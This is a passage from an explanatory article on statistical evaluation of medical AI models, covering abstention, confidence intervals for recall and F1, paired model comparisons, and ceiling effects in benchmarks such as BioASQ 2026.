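Whether withholding answers helps depends on what happens to the 50 patients whose answers were withheld. If a doctor sends them all for scans, the hospital finds 90 clots with 30 unnecessary scans, which is better than Model B, which finds 90 clots with 110 unnecessary scans. If nobody follows them up, the hospital misses 40 clots, as before. An evaluator should report how many withheld cases were positive in the answer key, and compute recall both over all positive cases and over only the attempted ones.

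*I-CALM* (2026) argues that lower coverage is desirable when a model withholds answers that are likely to be wrong, and harmful when it withholds correct ones too. The abstention rate alone can't distinguish the two. *Knowing When to Abstain* (Machcha, Yerra and colleagues, 2026) added an option to abstain to medical exam questions and made versions with key details removed. Even highly accurate models often failed to abstain when uncertain, and larger models were not consistently better at abstaining. Comparing abstention rates on the two versions is more informative than either rate alone, because a model should abstain more often when key details are missing.

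Withholding answers can also prevent correct diagnoses. In *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, Yang and Wu (2026) gave three models 50 invented patients, each described at four levels of completeness. The models could give a diagnosis, ask for one more piece of information or hand the case to a doctor. For Qwen 3.8 27B, they compared this three-way choice with a version that could only diagnose or abstain. The three-way choice prevented some wrong diagnoses but also some correct ones.

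Yang and Wu separate asking for more evidence from handing the case over because the two lead to different next steps, which a single "abstain" option would hide. The distinction exposed a fault in Qwen. Even when given all the evidence, it asked for more in half of the cases, while Gemini 3.7 Flash gave a diagnosis in 92%.

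## Small test sets and scores near the ceiling

Several scores in the earlier sections were calculated from very few cases. The wound-photograph test had two emergencies, so a model's recall on emergencies could only be 0%, 50% or 100%. Large tests can have the same weakness because, although accuracy uses every question, recall uses only the positive cases and precision uses only the cases the model labels positive.

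A confidence interval shows how far a score might have differed with other cases of the same kind. If evaluators drew many test sets and computed a 95% interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the model's true score. For k right answers out of n, with p = k/n and z = 1.96, Wilson's formula gives the two ends of the interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

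On the embolism test:

| | Model A | 95% interval | Model B | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 940/1,000 | 92.4–95.3% | 880/1,000 | 85.8–89.9% |
| Recall | 60/100 | 50.2–69.1% | 90/100 | 82.6–94.5% |
| Precision | 60/80 | 64.5–83.2% | 90/200 | 38.3–51.9% |

Model A's accuracy has an interval about 3 points wide, while its recall has one about 19 points wide.

The problem is worse for rare diseases. If 1% of the 1,000 patients had a clot, recall would be calculated from only ten people. A model that found nine of them would have a recall of 90%, with an interval from 59.6% to 98.2%. Finding 90 out of 100 would narrow the interval to 82.6–94.5%, but at that prevalence the test would need 10,000 patients to include 100 with a clot. Recall is therefore often the least certain metric for a rare disease, even though it matters most. In the clinical-notes study, some models found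 all 12 patients with HIV or AIDS, which is still compatible with a true recall of 76%.

Many evaluators use a simpler formula, p ± 1.96√(p(1 − p)/n), which relies on a normal approximation. For 9 correct answers out of 10, it gives an interval from 71% to 109%, and for 10 out of 10, an interval of zero width. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues against this approximation for tests with fewer than a few hundred questions. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) notes that error bars are still largely missing from question-and-answer tests of language models.

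### An interval for F1

F1 is not a simple proportion, so Wilson's formula does not apply to it directly. Lam, Gopal and Qian (2023), in *Confidence Intervals for the F1 Score*, get around this with F-star, the rescaled F1 from the section on exchange rates. F-star is TP / (TP + FP + FN), which is a proportion. For Model A:

1. F-star is 60/120, or 0.5.
2. Wilson's formula with n = 120 gives an interval from 0.412 to 0.588.
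3. Converting each end with F1 = 2F-star / (1 + F-star) gives an interval for F1 from 0.58 to 0.74.

The conversion works because F1 always rises when F-star rises. Model B's F1 of 0.60 has an interval from 0.53 to 0.66. In simulations by Lam and colleagues, this method and a closely related one performed better than two older methods.

Macro-F1 needs a different confidence interval formula because it averages several F1 scores. Takahashi, Yamamoto and colleagues (2021) provide one in *Confidence interval for micro-averaged F1 and macro-averaged F1 scores*.

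The bootstrap works for almost any metric and needs no special formula. The evaluator draws test questions at random, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new set is as large as the original. Some questions appear more than once and others not at all. The evaluator computes the metric on this set and repeats the process, say, 1,000 times. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results are the ends of the interval. *Comparing supervised machine learning and large language models in title-abstract screening* used this procedure for every metric except F1, for which it used Takahashi's formula. The bootstrap fails when the original score is perfect, because every new set also gets a perfect score and the interval has zero width.

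### Two models, one set of questions

When two models answer the same questions, comparing their separate confidence intervals ignores which questions each model got right. Suppose one model finds 90 of 100 clots and another finds 84. Their 95% intervals overlap (82.6–94.5% and 75.6–89.9%), but the patients in whom only one model found the clot provide better evidence of whether the models differ.

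If the first model found every clot that the second found and six more, the disagreements would split 6 to 0, and two equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven only 3% of the time. If the first instead found 16 clots that the second missed, and the second found 10 that the first missed, the recalls would be the same, but equally good models would produce a split at least that uneven 33% of the time. Statisticians call this comparison McNemar's test.

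The evaluator can bootstrap the difference in F1 by resampling the questions with replacement, keeping both models' answers with each question, and subtracting one model's F1 from the other's on each new set. Suppose Model B flags every patient that Model A flags, and 120 others. Model A's lead in F1 is 0.067, with an interval from roughly −0.01 to 0.15, so it could be luck even with 1,000 patients. Model B's lead in recall is very unlikely to be luck, because Model B flags 30 patients with clots that Model A misses and misses none that Model A flags.

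Hsu, Liu and Shyr (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Statistical Inference and Power Analysis*, offer free software that tests differences in F1 and calculates how many cases a study needs. When the software compares two models, it assumes that their answers are independent. This is rarely true of models tested on the same questions, since they tend to get the same hard ones wrong. Hsu and colleagues cite a separate method for that case.

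### Sixty questions asked seven times

Repeating questions gives more answers without making the test set larger. Al-waqeerah, Bashah and colleagues (2026), in *AI in respiratory care*, tested six models on 90 questions about chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a long-term lung condition, asking each question once a day for seven days. Sixty questions were closed-ended, half of them yes/no and half with four options, so each model gave 420 closed-ended answers. They calculated the published confidence intervals as if these were 420 separate cases.

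A model that gets a fact wrong once will probably get it wrong again. If 60 questions are each asked seven times, and r is the correlation between two answers to the same question, the 420 answers are equivalent to about 420 / (1 + 6r) independent ones. That is 420 if r is 0, and 60 if r is 1.

The published daily totals allow a rough estimate of r. Kimi K1.5, for example, got between 57 and 60 questions right each day. Across the six models, the daily totals had about 45% of the variance that independent answers would produce. r is therefore roughly 0.55, which means the 420 answers gave about as much information as 98 independent answers.

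| Number of independent answers | Kimi K1.5 (97.1% correct) | Gemini 3 (89.5% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| 420, as published | 95.1–98.4% | 86.2–92.1% |
| 98, the rough estimate | 91.7–99.1% | 81.9–94.2% |
| 60, if a model never changed its answers | 89.3–99.3% | 79.3–95.0% |

The published intervals for the best and worst models do not overlap, but the more realistic ones do. Kimi may still be better, and a paired comparison over the 60 questions would test that.

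Al-waqeerah and colleagues acknowledge that the answers were not fully independent, but call the findings robust because every comparison between models had a p-value below 0.001. This defence is weak because the test behind those p-values also assumes independence. The researchers recommend that future studies use regression methods that group the answers by question. Averaging each question's seven answers and bootstrapping over the 60 questions would be simpler. Repeated answers are still useful for measuring a model's consistency.

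### BioASQ 2026: perfect scores on 11 questions

Many systems now score at or near the maximum on yes/no questions in BioASQ, the biomedical competition that moved from accuracy to macro-F1 for these questions. *Overview of BioASQ 2026* (Nentidis, Katsimpras and colleagues, 2026) gives preliminary results for four batches of questions. Systems had to find their own evidence in one phase, and experts supplied it in the other. The last column shows the 95% interval for the accuracy of a system that answers every question in the batch correctly.

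| Batch | Yes/no questions | Best macro-F1, own evidence | Best macro-F1, experts' evidence | Interval for a perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 82–100% |
| 2 | 21 | 0.948 | 1.000 | 85–100% |
| 3 | 11 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 74–100% |
| 4 | 16 | 0.935 | 1.000 | 81–100% |

BioASQ's *Task 14b* results page lists every system in the phase where systems answered without evidence from experts. In the third batch, 26 of 63 systems answered every yes/no question correctly and another 15 made one mistake. Judging from the scores, this batch had eight "yes" questions and three "no" questions. A single mistake therefore lowered a perfect macro-F1 by 0.105 on a "yes" question or 0.129 on a "no" question, which looks like a large gap on a leaderboard.

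The rankings were also unstable. The only system with a perfect score in the first batch, "Biomedical QA s3", tied for tenth in the second. Combining the batches helps only a little. Among entries that appeared in all four under the same name, the best two each got 61 of 65 questions right, and 20 others were within four answers of them.

Ribeiro, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *BIT.UA at BioASQ 14B*, describe one team's entries and conclude that "yes/no F1 was a poor discriminator". They found that questions asking for a name or a list separated the systems more clearly. In the third batch, the 26 systems with perfect yes/no scores had F1 scores from 0.17 to 0.33 on list questions. There were only 17 list questions, so some of that spread is also luck.

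### Nine models within four answers

Scores near the ceiling can also limit a comparison. Xie, Wei and colleagues (2026) wrote 157 new closed-ended questions for *Comparative performance of nine large language models on professional Parkinson's disease tasks* and gave them to nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6, in July 2026. Each model answered between 151 and 155 questions correctly (96.2% to 98.7%). Cochran's Q test, which extends McNemar's test to more than two models, found no significant difference (p = 0.606).

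The best and worst models differ by four answers. Even if all their disagreements favoured the best model, equally good models would produce a 4-to-0 split 12.5% of the time, so the gap could be due to chance, although this does not prove that the models are equally good. Repeating the questions would have added little, because when Xie and colleagues asked ten of the test's questions three times, the clinical conclusion changed in only 3 of 90 combinations of model and question.

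Changing the metric would not help either, because accuracy, F1 and the Matthews correlation coefficient all summarise the same answers, and hardly any of those are wrong. Some summaries only make the gap look bigger. The worst model made six errors and the best made two, which can be reported as a threefold difference in error rate.

A score can stall below the ceiling, though. Accuracy can hide a weakness that shows up in another metric, as with the "maybe" questions on PubMedQA, so it helps to check whether the remaining errors are concentrated in one class before replacing a test.

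### What can separate the models again

Harder questions can keep scores below the ceiling, but questions that experts consider hard may not be hard for models. Xie and colleagues sorted their questions into four levels of difficulty, and the gaps between models in expert-rated factual accuracy did not grow consistently with difficulty. A doctor may not know an obscure fact that a model learned from a textbook. A better way to find hard questions is to try them first on several models that won't be in the final comparison, because choosing questions that a model got wrong would bias the comparison against it.

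Paired questions, like the clinical notes that differed by one sentence, make a test harder without requiring more obscure knowledge, because a model has to get both versions right.

Open-ended questions also separated the models better. Xie and colleagues measured separation with Kendall's W, which is 0 if the models' ranking shows no consistency across questions and 1 if it is the same on every question. For factual accuracy, W was 0.020 on closed-ended questions and 0.121 on the 43 open-ended ones. It was higher still for ratings of clinical reasoning (0.256) and overall quality (0.301), which covered both kinds of question. Longer replies tended to get higher ratings for reasoning and quality, but not for factual accuracy, so part of that separation may reflect length.

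Open-ended questions can also measure a different ability. In the respiratory study, Gemini 3 came last on closed-ended questions and first on open-ended ones. A model that does better on open-ended questions won't necessarily be better at answering yes-or-no questions.

When scores are near the ceiling, the few remaining errors are worth examining individually. The nine models gave a total of 40 wrong answers on the closed-ended Parkinson's questions, few enough for clinicians to rate each one for harm. Clinicians could find a dangerous mistake this way, but finding none would not show that a model is safe, because a model with no severe errors on 157 questions could still have a true severe-error rate as high as 2.4%.

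For detection tasks, the most direct remedy is to add positive cases. Estimating a recall of 90% to within about 3 points takes roughly 380 of them. At 1% prevalence, that means testing 38,000 patients, so evaluators usually have to collect positive cases deliberately. They then have to recalculate precision for the prevalence in the clinic. When the disease is rare, a small error in specificity can change that result greatly. At 1% prevalence and 90% recall, precision is 48% if specificity is 99% and 31% if it is 98%, so the test set also needs many patients without the disease to estimate specificity accurately.
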